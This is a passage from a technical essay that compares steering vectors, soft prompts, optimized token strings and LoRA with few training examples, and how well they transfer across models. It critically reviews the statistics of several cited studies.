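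They still count this as support for their claim that many vectors are equivalent, because replacing the steering vector with a random one changed the scores even more. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves it by √2 times that length, so the replacement is a larger change. If every direction mattered equally, the ratio of the two effects would be about 0.71. In the Qwen model, the five ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73. In Llama they were lower, between 0.47 and 0.68, which gives the claim some support in that model. It is therefore not safe to ignore a long leftover, and starting from zero avoids it without any drawback.

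### One sentence stored in one vector

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested how much a single vector can hold. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights and 768 numbers per activation, and trained a separate vector for each sentence in a set taken from films, books, news and Wikipedia. They gave the model only a marker for the beginning of a sentence and trained each vector to make its target sentence as probable as possible.

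With the vector added at layer 6 of 12, the model reproduced sentences of up to 128 tokens with a BLEU score of 100 out of 100, or 99.8 when the vector was added only at the first token. The score fell to 34.0 when a vector of the same size was added to the input embeddings, and to 6.7 when it was added just before the output.

Subramani and colleagues then trained eight vectors from different random starts for each of 64 sentences from books. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the text exactly. They plotted the vectors for twenty sentences in two dimensions, and the eight for each sentence formed a tight cluster, well apart from the others. Such plots tend to exaggerate clusters, and the paper doesn't report cosine similarities between the vectors. A better sign of agreement is that the average of the eight vectors still reproduced its sentence, with a mean BLEU score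 of 99.4.

This is far more stable than the prefix-tuning runs with twenty seeds, but the test is much easier, because each vector only had to reproduce the output it was fitted to. A single example doesn't show which parts of the output are style and which are content. If the press office trained a vector on the library notice alone, the vector could lower the loss by making "No library on Monday" the likely opening for any draft. Adding the second pair, about the road budget, would raise the loss for such a vector. Eight pairs on different subjects force the vector to use the draft to some extent, though it could still learn a phrase that recurs in several house versions.

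Averaging is another way to remove the content. Subramani and colleagues trained one vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, averaged each group, and took the difference between the averages. To change the sentiment of a new review, they trained a vector that reproduced it and added a multiple of this difference. Adding 1.5 times the difference changed "the desserts were very bland" to "the desserts were very tasty". The results were comparable to those of some older systems built for the task. They stayed competitive with as few as ten reviews per group, so a direction from twenty trained vectors carried over to new sentences. But the text became less fluent at high strengths. Subtracting 1.5 times the difference turned a review that praised the taste into one that repeated "bitter" over and over.

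### 48,000 examples and a change of notation

Overfitting to a few examples should disappear with enough examples. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained vectors on tens of thousands of examples and then changed the test inputs. The task for their model, a Qwen3.6 with 35 billion weights, was to turn four whole numbers between −50 and 50 into four others, following a rule set by a small neural network with random weights. This rule could not have been in the model's original training data.

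The steering vector started as 2,048 random numbers and was added at the last token of the question. Training lowered the usual loss on 48,000 examples, and another 2,000 were used to choose the layer, learning rate and number of passes. The vector had little room to memorize individual answers, because there were about 23 training examples for each trainable number. A ten-token soft prompt for the same model would have 20,480 numbers, ten times as many.

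The table gives R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always giving the average answer, and negative for predictions worse than that. The linear fit predicts each output from the four inputs without a language model. One LoRA model learned from 50,000 examples of the task. The other learned only from the first model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text, and this kind of learning is the paper's main subject.

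| Test inputs | Linear fit | Steering vector | LoRA, task examples | LoRA, unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New whole numbers | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| The same plus one half | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Whole numbers as words | 0.27 | −0.13 | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The vector scored the same on new whole numbers as on the validation examples. It beat the linear fit on the new numbers, so it had drawn out part of a nonlinear rule. Adding one half to every input cut the vector's R² by 72 per cent and each LoRA model's by about 24 per cent. With the numbers written as English words, the vector did worse than always giving the average.

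Dubiński and colleagues describe the half-integers as lying between the training points, but the gap is tiny. The small network divides its inputs by 50, so one half becomes a shift of 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The correct answers probably hardly changed, since the error of the linear fit stayed the same. The notation changed a lot, because every number now had a decimal point. The vector seems to have relied on how the model represents whole numbers written in digits. More examples written as whole numbers would not have penalized this reliance.

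A second task gave a similar result. The model had to count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, and the count never exceeded ten in training. The best vector raised accuracy from 27.3 to 48.8 per cent on counts up to ten. The second figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers measured it on the same questions they had used to choose the settings. On 1,500 questions with counts from 11 to 15, the steered model got none right. The unsteered model got only 0.1 per cent right, so the vector did little harm there, but it didn't help either. The steered model may have learned that no answer exceeds ten, since that rule fits every training example.

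The paper trained no soft prompts, so it doesn't show whether they would have held up better. It tested written prompts, which did worse than the vector on both tasks. With 128 worked examples in the prompt, the average error on the number task was 5.59, compared with 3.54 for the vector and 5.46 for always giving the average answer.

The comparison could exaggerate the second LoRA model's lead over the vector, because the researchers tried three random networks and reported the vector only for the one on which that model had done best. But this doesn't explain the vector's own fall. They also reported only one vector per task, so the effect of the random start is unknown.

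### Soft prompts, LoRA and vectors under one loss

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, come closer to a direct comparison. They wanted a small model to imitate a larger system, in which a second model checks each answer and replaces harmful ones with a fixed refusal. Their distillation loss pushes the small model to give its usual answer when that answer would pass the check and the refusal when it would not. They trained soft prompts, LoRA and steering vectors with this loss, on one pass through 10,000 prompts, and tried seven learning rates for each method.

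On 400 harmful requests of a different kind from the training prompts, soft prompts improved the model most at every learning rate. LoRA also helped, but sometimes scored more than 20 points lower than soft prompts. Steering vectors slightly improved a Llama model with one billion parameters, but left the three-billion-parameter model worse than no training did. Alfarra and colleagues conclude that steering vectors lack the capacity for the task.

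The soft prompt had 100 vectors and the steering method had one, so the soft prompt had 100 times as many trainable parameters. The researchers matched LoRA, but not the steering vector, to the soft prompt's size. Among soft prompts of 10 to 200 vectors, longer ones scored higher, which fits their explanation. The task is also hard for a single vector, which must change some answers completely and leave the rest alone, whereas a house style applies to every text.

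Poor settings could produce the same result, however. Alfarra and colleagues always added the vector at layer 13, a common choice for models with 32 layers, although the smaller Llama has 16 layers and the larger one 28. Their highest learning rate was 0.003, whereas Dubiński and colleagues found 0.032 and 0.008 best for their two vectors. Training was also much shorter, with about 310 updates instead of 12,000 or more. Alfarra and colleagues' loss curve for soft prompts levels off after about 200 updates, but they give no curve for the vectors. Dubiński and colleagues used different models and tasks, so their settings may not carry over, but the vectors could have been undertrained.

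A soft prompt can also do a good deal with very few numbers. Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, trained a single input embedding for each of fifteen simple behaviours, such as answering in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words. One embedding has as many numbers as a steering vector at one layer. They placed it after the user's question x and minimized

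L = KL(Pr(y | x, written instruction) ‖ Pr(y | x, trained embedding))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence used earlier to compare "evil twins". Each embedding alone worked about as well as the written instruction it replaced. When Radevski and colleagues put two of them side by side in Qwen3 8B, the answers met both requirements 81.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent for mean-difference vectors. That gap mixes two differences, since the embeddings were trained and the vectors were averages, and the steered text was often broken. But the good results do show that a count of trainable numbers says little about what a method can express. An embedding at the input passes through every layer, and each token of the answer can attend to it separately.

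This loss could also train a steering vector, and it uses each example more fully because the KL loss compares probabilities for the entire vocabulary, while the ordinary loss uses only the probability of the correct next token. But it requires an instruction that already produces the desired behaviour, which the press office lacks. Radevski and colleagues also used 50,000 prompts per behaviour, and they worded each instruction in ten ways to keep the embedding from overfitting to one phrasing.

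### Capacity with eight pairs

Extra capacity can help a method fit the task more closely when there are 10,000 or 50,000 training prompts. With only eight pairs, the ordinary loss can become very low while the method is using a small part of its capacity, and the rest can only fit features that those pairs happen to have. A method with less capacity has fewer ways to fit such features.

The counting bound from the token searches gives a rough idea of the difference. A method that trains k numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 2^(16k) possible settings, so 16k ln 2 replaces L ln V in the bound. The last column gives the number of examples at which the bound limits the gap in error rates to 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence.

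| Fitted object | Trainable numbers | Logarithm of the count | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-token string | none | 108 | 5,560 |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 45,400 | 2.3 million |
| Ten-token soft prompt | 40,960 | 454,000 | 23 million |

The vector needs a tenth as many examples as the soft prompt, but about 400 times as many as a string of ten tokens. With eight examples, none of the three has a useful guarantee. As with the prompts for CLIP, the true gap may be far smaller than the bound, because most possible settings have effects that training would never select.

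Training fewer numbers also helps only if the solutions this rules out are mostly bad. In GPT-2, a vector of 768 numbers was enough to store a whole sentence, so a vector of 4,096 has plenty of room for the wording of eight short notices. On the number task, a vector with only 2,048 numbers still came to depend on the notation. Alfarra and colleagues found that longer soft prompts did better with 10,000 training prompts, but they did not repeat the comparison with only a handful, where shorter ones could do better.

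## Twenty-three methods on the same small training sets

Finding out whether steering vectors work better with few examples requires fitting many methods to the same small samples. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a test suite called SteerScope, which covers 19 methods that change a model's activations, two kinds of written prompt, LoRA and full fine-tuning. The models are two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with two billion (2B) and nine billion (9B) weights.

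### One concept in 144 rows

Each method is meant to make the model bring a given concept into its answers. For each of 500 concepts, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 72 instructions twice, once working the concept in and once avoiding it. This gives 144 labelled rows per concept, one for each answer. A pair counts as two rows, so the press office's eight pairs would make sixteen.

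GPT-4o-mini then rated the steered model's answers to new instructions. It gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean

O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

or 0 if any of the three is 0. Suppose the concept is ships and the instruction asks how to boil an egg. A fluent answer that is clearly about ships but barely mentions eggs gets C = 2, I = 1 and F = 2, so O is 1.5. A perfect recipe without a ship scores 0. The unsteered model rarely mentions the concept, so its score is usually close to zero. Yang and colleagues report each method's gain, which is its score minus that of the unsteered model.

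The scoring scheme comes from *AxBench* (2025), an earlier comparison of steering methods. Five people also rated thirty answers each for that comparison, and their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with those of the judge, GPT-4o-mini. The judge therefore agrees with people only moderately, but about as well as they agree with one another.

### Five samples of 24 rows

SteerScope measures how much a method depends on its training data in two ways. Sample efficiency is the percentage of the full gain that a method reaches with fewer rows. If G(n) is the gain with n rows, then

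Eff(n) = 100 × G(n) / G(144).

A method that gains 0.2 with 12 rows and 0.5 with all 144 has an efficiency of 40 per cent at 12 rows.

To measure sensitivity to the choice of sample, Yang and colleagues fitted each method to five random samples of 24 rows. They computed the standard deviation of the five gains for each of 50 concepts and averaged the 50 results. The training seed stayed fixed, and the model always chose the most probable next token, so only the rows changed.

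A-PSR and LoReFT are more flexible than a plain steering vector. A-PSR trains a direction at every layer, with a gate that sets the strength for each token. LoReFT trains a small transformation of the activations at four layers. SSV is a plain steering vector trained at layer 20, and DiffMean is the mean-difference vector at the same layer. The random control is DiffMean with shuffled labels. All figures are for 24 rows, and the last column gives the gain on the larger model.

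| Method | Gain, 2B | Spread, 2B | Spread ÷ gain | Gain, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.785 | 0 | 0 | 1.062 |
| A-PSR | 0.628 | 0.119 | 0.19 | 0.914 |
| LoReFT | 0.534 | 0.124 | 0.23 | 0.587 |
| LoRA | 0.392 | 0.100 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| SSV | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.92 | −0.001 |
| DiffMean | 0.027 | 0.039 | 1.47 | 0.209 |
| Random control | −0.017 | 0.034 | none | 0.007 |

DiffMean has the smallest spread of the table's five fitted methods on the 2B model, at 0.039. But a vector from shuffled labels has almost the same spread, so most of DiffMean's spread could come from adding any vector at all. Its gain of 0.027 is also tiny. If a successful answer scores 1.5, that gain amounts to one more success in about 57 answers, compared with roughly two in five for A-PSR.

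Dividing the spread by the gain corrects for this but creates other problems. The ratio is meaningless when the gain is negative, and it can take almost any value when the gain is near zero. Another method, Spherical Steering, has a spread of 0.043 and a gain of 0.0009, which gives a ratio of 48, although its results vary only slightly more than DiffMean's.

A ratio above 1 also doesn't mean that the average gain is due to chance. DiffMean's gain is an average over 250 fitted vectors, five for each concept, so the choice of rows adds an error of only about 0.0025 (0.039/√250). The choice of concepts and test questions adds some more. The ratio is still informative for someone who needs just one concept. If that concept's gain had the average size and spread and followed a bell curve, about one in four samples of 24 rows would produce a vector that did worse than no steering.

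### Too few updates, or the wrong layer

SSV's weak result on the 2B model may be due as much to too few training updates as to too few examples. SSV makes three passes through the data in batches of six. If Yang and colleagues kept these settings for the small samples, 24 rows gave at most twelve updates, compared with up to 72 for the full set. A-PSR makes fifteen passes and updates after every example, so it had at least 180 updates even if it used only the twelve or so rows that express the concept. Chen and colleagues found the same confound between data size and training steps in prefix tuning.

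On the 9B model, SSV hardly worked even with all 144 rows. In a separate test with English questions, it gained 0.057, compared with 0.359 on the 2B model. Yang and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of passes for both models, and those settings may not suit the larger one.

DiffMean did much better on the 9B model, with a gain of 0.209. This could be because the larger model represents the concepts more clearly, but layer 20 is also 77 per cent of the way through the 2B model's 26 layers and 48 per cent of the way through the 9B model's 42. Without a test of other layers, we can't tell whether the smaller model is harder to steer or whether layer 20 was a poor choice for it.

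Yang and colleagues chose one strength per method from the results on all 144 rows and kept it for the smaller samples. A mean-difference vector from 24 rows may need a different strength because of sampling error.

### From 6 to 144 rows

Yang and colleagues measured sample efficiency with 6, 12, 36 and 72 rows. On the 9B model, DiffMean and HyperSteer kept a relatively large share of their full gain with only a few rows. HyperSteer is a network, trained jointly on many concepts, that generates a steering vector from a description of a concept. A-PSR, LoRA and two other trained methods, FLAS and ReFT-r1, needed more data. With more rows, most methods gradually approached their full gain, with occasional dips.

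Some dips are probably noise. Each point on a curve averages the scores of 500 answers, from ten questions for each of 50 concepts. If single-answer scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average has a standard error of about 0.036, a tenth of DiffMean's full gain on the 9B model.

The results with 24 rows allow a rough check of the claim about DiffMean. The table divides each method's gain at 24 rows by its gain at 144 rows in the English test. These ratios measure data efficiency only approximately, because the two tests used different questions and partly different concepts, and the English test sampled answers at random. The written prompt and SAE, which adds a direction from an existing dictionary of the model's features, use no rows, so both would score 100 per cent if the tests were equivalent. Their distance from 100 per cent shows how much the differences between the tests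 matter.

| Method | Share of full gain, 2B | Share of full gain, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 93% | 103% |
| SAE | 36% | 90% |
| A-PSR | 66% | 78% |
| LoReFT | 61% | 64% |
| HyperSteer | 43% | 78% |
| LoRA | 49% | 14% |
| DiffMean | 12% | 60% |

On the 9B model, DiffMean keeps a good part of its effect, but no more than A-PSR or LoReFT at this sample size. It might still have an advantage at 6 or 12 rows, which this check doesn't cover. On the 2B model, it keeps only 12 per cent. Part of that drop may come from the change of test, since SAE lost almost two thirds of its gain with no change in its data. If DiffMean lost as much for the same reason, it would have kept about a third of its effect on an unchanged test. The 2B results therefore don't support the claim that mean-difference vectors keep much of their effect with few examples.

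A method with a high share can still have a small gain. On the 9B model, DiffMean gains 0.35 with all 144 rows, while A-PSR gains 0.91 with only 24. Someone with 24 examples would therefore do better with A-PSR, even though it supposedly needs more data.

### Questions in four other languages

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the effect persists when the language of the input changes. They built each vector from all 144 rows, then asked the same questions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Retention is the average gain in the four non-English languages divided by the gain in English.

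| Method | English, 2B | Others, 2B | Retention, 2B | English, 9B | Others, 9B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| LoReFT | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| SSV | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.03 | not reported |
| DiffMean | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.88 |

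DiffMean lost more than half of its gain on the 2B model outside English because it damaged the text more there. Fluency fell by 0.26 points in English and by 0.58 in the other languages, and relevance fell by 0.27 and 0.61. The vector raised concept expression by 0.31 points in both cases, so a test that only checked whether the answer mentioned the concept would have missed the loss.

Most methods had this problem to some degree. Of the 13 that worked well enough on the 2B model to compare, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency.

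Like the ratio of spread to gain, retention is unreliable for weak methods. Yang and colleagues leave it out when the English gain is below 0.1. On the 9B model, this cutoff excluded a method with a gain of 0.096, whose retention would have been 1.49, but kept one with a gain of 0.106 and a retention of 1.02.

### Prompts that never saw the rows

The written prompt has the highest gain at 24 rows on both models. It also has no sample sensitivity, because DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote each prompt from the concept's name without access to any of the rows, so changing the rows could not change the prompt. Its zero sensitivity is therefore not evidence that prompts are more stable than vectors.

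The concept's name is also a large advantage, because it was part of the instruction for generating the rows and the judge used it to score the answers. A prompt that contains the name specifies exactly what the judge scores, while DiffMean has to recover the concept from two dozen answers. Several of the steering methods also use the name. A-PSR trains with the same written prompt, and HyperSteer takes the concept's description as input. On the 9B model, the four methods with the highest gains at 24 rows all had access to the name in some form. LoReFT, the best method that learned only from the rows, came fifth. Access to the name did not guarantee a large gain, however, since a version of A-PSR that acts on only one layer gained 0.128 on the 2B model.

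Yang and colleagues conclude that any activation method that expresses concepts more strongly than the written prompt also causes more side effects. They measured eleven side effects, including changes in fluency, factual knowledge and mathematical ability. *AxBench* had also found that written prompts beat steering on average, although ReFT-r1 was competitive on the 2B model. These results are useful to anyone who can name the desired behaviour, but the press office can't name it.

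SteerScope included no soft prompts, optimized token strings or prompt optimizers. It could test fitted prompts on equal terms by having a language model write a prompt from each 24-row sample without knowing the concept's name, or by training a soft prompt on each sample. Either method would allow the prompts' sample sensitivity to be measured and compared with that of the vectors.

### Five examples per class for a soft prompt and a vector

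Comparisons of this kind are rare. The 2026 survey *Efficient Task Adaptation in Large Language Models* notes that researchers often compare learned vectors with vectors derived from examples in a prompt, but overlook how similar learned vectors are to soft prompts. Alfarra and colleagues compared soft prompts with steering vectors, but used 10,000 training prompts.

*Implicit In-context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison with few examples. The researchers used Llama 2 7B on nine text classification tasks, usually with five labelled examples per class, and repeated each experiment with five seeds. One method they tested trains a soft prompt on the examples. Another, the in-context vector, uses the difference between the activations for the questions and the answers.

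Their own method, I2CL, lies between averaging and training. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on each example separately. In every layer, record the outputs of the two components, attention and the feed-forward network, at the last token.
2. Average each output over the examples. Call the averages ā and m̄.
3. On a new input, replace the attention output a with λā + βa, and treat the feed-forward output in the same way with its own λ and β.
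4. Train these four numbers per layer, 128 in all, on the same examples, with a little random noise added to the activations.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations over the five seeds. The last column averages the standard deviations over all nine tasks.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | Question types | Average of nine tasks | Average spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
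| No examples | 83.0 | 70.2 | 50.0 | 58.1 | none |
| Examples pasted into the prompt | 94.4 ± 1.4 | 85.7 ± 2.0 | 77.3 ± 4.4 | 76.4 | 2.6 |
| Soft prompt | 56.2 ± 7.0 | 78.0 ± 7.6 | 55.2 ± 4.1 | 54.9 | 5.2 |
| LoRA | 84.8 ± 6.6 | 83.8 ± 2.3 | 76.0 ± 10.8 | 73.2 | 6.4 |
| In-context vector | 86.3 ± 0.6 | 72.4 ± 0.4 | 63.8 ± 0.2 | 64.4 | 0.8 |
| I2CL | 87.7 ± 2.5 | 85.5 ± 1.2 | 78.6 ± 5.3 | 75.1 | 3.0 |

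The soft prompt was less accurate than the unmodified model on five of the nine tasks, and its results varied widely. On the same tasks, the in-context vector was more accurate than the soft prompt, and its results varied much less. It improved on the unmodified model on all nine tasks, by an average of 6.3 points, which makes its small spread more meaningful than DiffMean's on the 2B model.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the soft prompt, which was a single vector of 4,096 trainable numbers, whereas Lester and colleagues used a hundred vectors by default. The in-context vector had a separate part for every layer, and Li and colleagues adjusted its strength by hand for each task and reported the best result. They attribute the soft prompt's failure to the scarcity of data, but LoRA learned from the same few examples and averaged 73.2 per cent, so the soft prompt's length or training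 settings may be partly to blame. Each seed also drew new examples, so the spreads combine variation due to the seed with variation due to the choice of examples.

I2CL depended little on which examples it received. Li and colleagues drew twenty groups of examples and kept the one that worked worst when pasted into the prompt. This group lowered accuracy by about 7 points when pasted into the prompt and by about half a point when used with I2CL. Giving the examples random labels also made little difference to the averaged vector, although training the 128 numbers required correct labels.

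The method was far more sensitive to its settings. Training with ten times as much noise lowered average accuracy from 75.1 to 40.5 per cent, well below the unmodified model's. When Li and colleagues added the averages without rescaling the model's own outputs, as an ordinary steering vector does, accuracy was 63.6 per cent, close to the in-context vector's. Most of I2CL's advantage over the in-context vector therefore seems to come from the rescaling.

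*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) also compares trained vectors with a soft-prompt baseline when examples are scarce. The soft prompt translated 71 per cent of words correctly from English to French but only 22 per cent from English to German. LoRA scored 68 and 61 per cent, so the difficulty of the German task does not fully explain the soft prompt's low score.

None of these experiments fits an optimized token string and a vector independently to the same examples. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) instead computes vectors from token strings. In a German test on Gemma 2 2B, the study optimized a separate string for each of 30 prompts, appended it to the prompt and recorded how the activations changed. Adding that change back without the string worked for 19 of the 30 prompts at the better of two strengths. The average of all 30 changes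 worked for 24, even though each individual change came from a string optimized for the prompt on which it was tested. Averaging may have removed some effects specific to each string, but the average was tested on the same 30 prompts used to compute it.

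## When the model is replaced

Users may have to move a working prompt or vector to another model because a better one has come out or a provider has shut the old one down. The fairest measure of the damage is still how much worse it performs than one refitted to the new model. The most detailed controlled tests date from 2022 and 2023 and used models with at most 1.5 billion weights. Later studies used larger models but moved readable prompts instead of token strings or soft prompts.

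### Token strings on fifteen models

*Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) measured how well AutoPrompt strings work on models other than the one used in the search. The task was to complete facts, such as filling in "Florence" as Dante's place of birth. AutoPrompt produced a five-token string for each of 41 relations, such as place of death or manufacturer. It fitted each string to about 600 known facts on average, so these prompts were not optimized on just a few examples.

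The researchers ran the search on fifteen models and tested each model's strings on the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the models. The last row averages the published figures for the thirteen models used in neither of the two searches.

| Model tested | Handwritten prompts | Strings from BERT-base | Strings from BERT-base and T5-large | Strings fitted to the tested model |
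|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 35.8 | 47.0 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 31.6 | 37.8 | 38.6 | 44.1 |
| T5-small | 14.9 | 15.8 | 19.3 | 31.4 |
| BART-large | 27.1 | 26.7 | 33.7 | 26.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 17.0 | 18.3 | 19.7 | 15.4 |
| Average of thirteen | 20.5 | 24.7 | 27.4 | 30.7 |

Strings optimized on BERT-base scored six points lower than strings refit to the new model, but still four points higher than the handwritten prompts. The loss was small on BERT-large, a bigger model of the same family, and large on T5-small, where accuracy halved. There was no loss on GPT-2 XL, but only because the search had worked poorly on that model. All of these accuracies are low. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 26.9 per cent.

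Using two models in the search reduced the loss. One model proposed AutoPrompt's candidate tokens and another picked the best of them. When BERT-base proposed and T5-large picked, the resulting strings recovered almost half of the six points on models not used in the search, but the score on BERT-base itself fell from 50.1 to 41.1 per cent.

Accuracy depends heavily on which models are paired. Pairing BERT-base with a medium-sized GPT-2 gave an average accuracy of 27.0 per cent on the fifteen models, compared with 26.9 per cent for BERT-base alone. T5-large and the same GPT-2 averaged 16.0 per cent together, down from 18.9 per cent for each alone. Rakotonirina and colleagues picked the three pairs without looking at how well their strings transferred, but a user who could try only one pair might have chosen a bad one.

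One likely reason for the losses is that models split text differently. BERT-base's string for the location of a company contains "slalomgraphers", a word made of BERT's word pieces that another model may split differently. Strings from BERT-base and T5-large together contained a higher share of real English words than those from BERT-base alone, 86.0 per cent against 81.7. But strings from BERT-base and GPT-2 together had the highest share, 88.6 per cent, and transferred hardly better than those from BERT-base alone. Robustness to shuffling doesn't explain the difference in transfer either. T5-large's strings kept 36 per cent of their accuracy when shuffled, more than those of any other search, but were among the worst at transferring.

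### Soft prompts copied and translated

On their own models, soft prompts completed these facts better than token strings, averaging 43.4 per cent against 32.6, but they transferred far worse. Seven of the models have embeddings of the same width, 768 numbers, so Rakotonirina and colleagues could copy a soft prompt from one to another unchanged. When they copied soft prompts between unrelated models, accuracy was always below 5 per cent. Converting a soft prompt to ordinary text by replacing each vector with the nearest vocabulary token didn't help, since on BERT-base this reduced accuracy from 48.3 to 1.2 per cent even without a change of model.

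Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, tried to translate soft prompts instead of copying them. Two of them had also worked on the 2021 paper that introduced this form of soft prompt. Their idea was that both models have an embedding for the same word, so a list of words can serve as a dictionary between the two embedding spaces. The simplest version works as follows:

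1. Train a soft prompt P on the old model in the usual way.
2. Take 4,000 English tokens that both models know. Put their embeddings in the old model into a matrix V_old and their embeddings in the new model into V_new.
3. Find the matrix Y that makes ‖Y·V_old − V_new‖² as small as possible.
4. Use P′ = Y·P as the soft prompt for the new model.

Steps 2 and 3 need no task examples and no training of the new model, and the same Y works for every soft prompt. One variant replaced Y with a small neural network. The other wrote each vector of P as a weighted sum of the old model's token embeddings, then applied the same weights to the new model's token embeddings.

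The researchers tested these methods on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, using two datasets, SST2 and IMDB. They used three copies of T5-Base, identical except for the random seed of their original training, and one T5-Large. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the three methods, for soft prompts that began as embeddings of the class labels. The random prompts are untrained vectors of random numbers.

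| New model and task | No soft prompt | Random prompt | Translated prompt | Retrained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, SST2 | 59.2 | 56.3 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| T5-Base, IMDB | 65.6 | 62.8 | 67.1 | 94.2 |
| T5-Large, SST2 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 69.6 | 95.5 |
| T5-Large, IMDB | 77.2 | 81.0 | 80.3 | 96.1 |

Translated prompts scored 16 to 28 points lower than retrained ones. According to the paper's abstract, the best settings recycled 88.9 per cent of prompts successfully, meaning that they beat the model without a soft prompt. This figure is for prompts moved from T5-Base to T5-Large on IMDB, where the average random prompt also beat the model without a soft prompt. Only 51.8 per cent of the translated prompts beat an average random one. For the other combinations of task and model sizes, between 44 and 64 per cent of translated prompts beat the model without a soft prompt.

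Even these results depend on a lenient test, which compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers and took the more probable one as the model's answer. When the model had to write out its answer, translated prompts scored zero because the model wrote neither permitted answer.

How a prompt was initialized before its original training also mattered. On SST2, half of the prompts initialized with class-label embeddings beat the model without a soft prompt after translation, compared with only 29.6 per cent of those initialized randomly. The matrix Y is fitted to the embeddings of real words, so it may translate vectors far from them poorly. Y would also carry over any part of the random initialization that survived training, which might hurt performance in the new model.

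Longer training made prompts less portable. After 2,000 steps, accuracy on the old model was within 2.25 per cent of its maximum, but prompts saved later, at up to 20,000 steps, translated less reliably. Lester and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the quirks of the old model. Testing the old model on new examples wouldn't reveal this overfitting, since its accuracy hardly changes.

They also tried the penalty from *Prompt Waywardness*, which keeps a soft prompt close to the embeddings of a chosen text. With the penalty, the share of soft prompts that beat the model without a soft prompt rose from 55.6 to 61.1 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 69.2 to 63.9 per cent.

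### Readable prompts on newer models

Readable prompts seem to lose much less. Liu and colleagues optimized prompts for questions about images on three vision-language models, then ran them unchanged on Qwen3.5-4B. The three transferred prompts averaged between 71.5 and 73.1 over eight benchmarks, which is 1.9 to 3.5 points below the 75.0 scored by a prompt that the same optimizer had fitted to Qwen3.5-4B. Liu and colleagues stress that all three beat a TextGrad prompt fitted directly to the new model, which scored 70.3, but that comparison mixes the effect of moving a prompt with the difference between two optimizers.

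In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), each of four models corrected grammar best with the prompt optimized for it, though Gemini's prompt also raised Claude's score from 57.56 to 58.36. The advantage of a model's own prompt is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose each prompt from about a hundred candidates by its score on a development set, then compared the four prompts on that same set. This selection favored prompts that happened to suit their own model on those sentences.

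A prompt optimized for one model can also do worse on another than the unoptimized prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) optimized prompts that help Qwen3.5-9B sort the messages of a group chat into separate conversations. On Gemma 4 12B, the "task" prompt did at least as well as the unoptimized starting prompt, but the "chat" prompt, which had consistently improved Qwen's results, did worse than the starting prompt under most of the methods for assigning messages. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) also reports uneven transfer, on 559 chess puzzles. Four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, improved significantly with prompts optimized for other models, but the benefit depended on the pairing of prompt and model.

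Trimming a prompt for one model can remove text that another model needs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts containing worked examples as far as possible for one model, then ran them on five others. Prompts trimmed for Gemma 2 9B still met 96.7 per cent of the requirements on average. Very short prompts transferred less well, including those cut to 68 and 93 tokens for two of the models. A token string pruned on one model, as in the experiments on unreadable strings, might therefore work poorly on another.

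The evidence on model size is mixed. The chess paper summarizes earlier work as showing that prompts transfer well from small models to large ones and badly in the other direction. Melamed and colleagues concluded the opposite for their "evil twins", and Lester and colleagues found translation from T5-Large to T5-Base more reliable than translation between two copies of T5-Base. With AutoPrompt, strings from larger models lost more when transferred (a correlation of 0.6 between size and loss). But the largest of those models were from the GPT-2 and T5 families, whose strings transferred badly anyway, so the correlation may have little to do with size.

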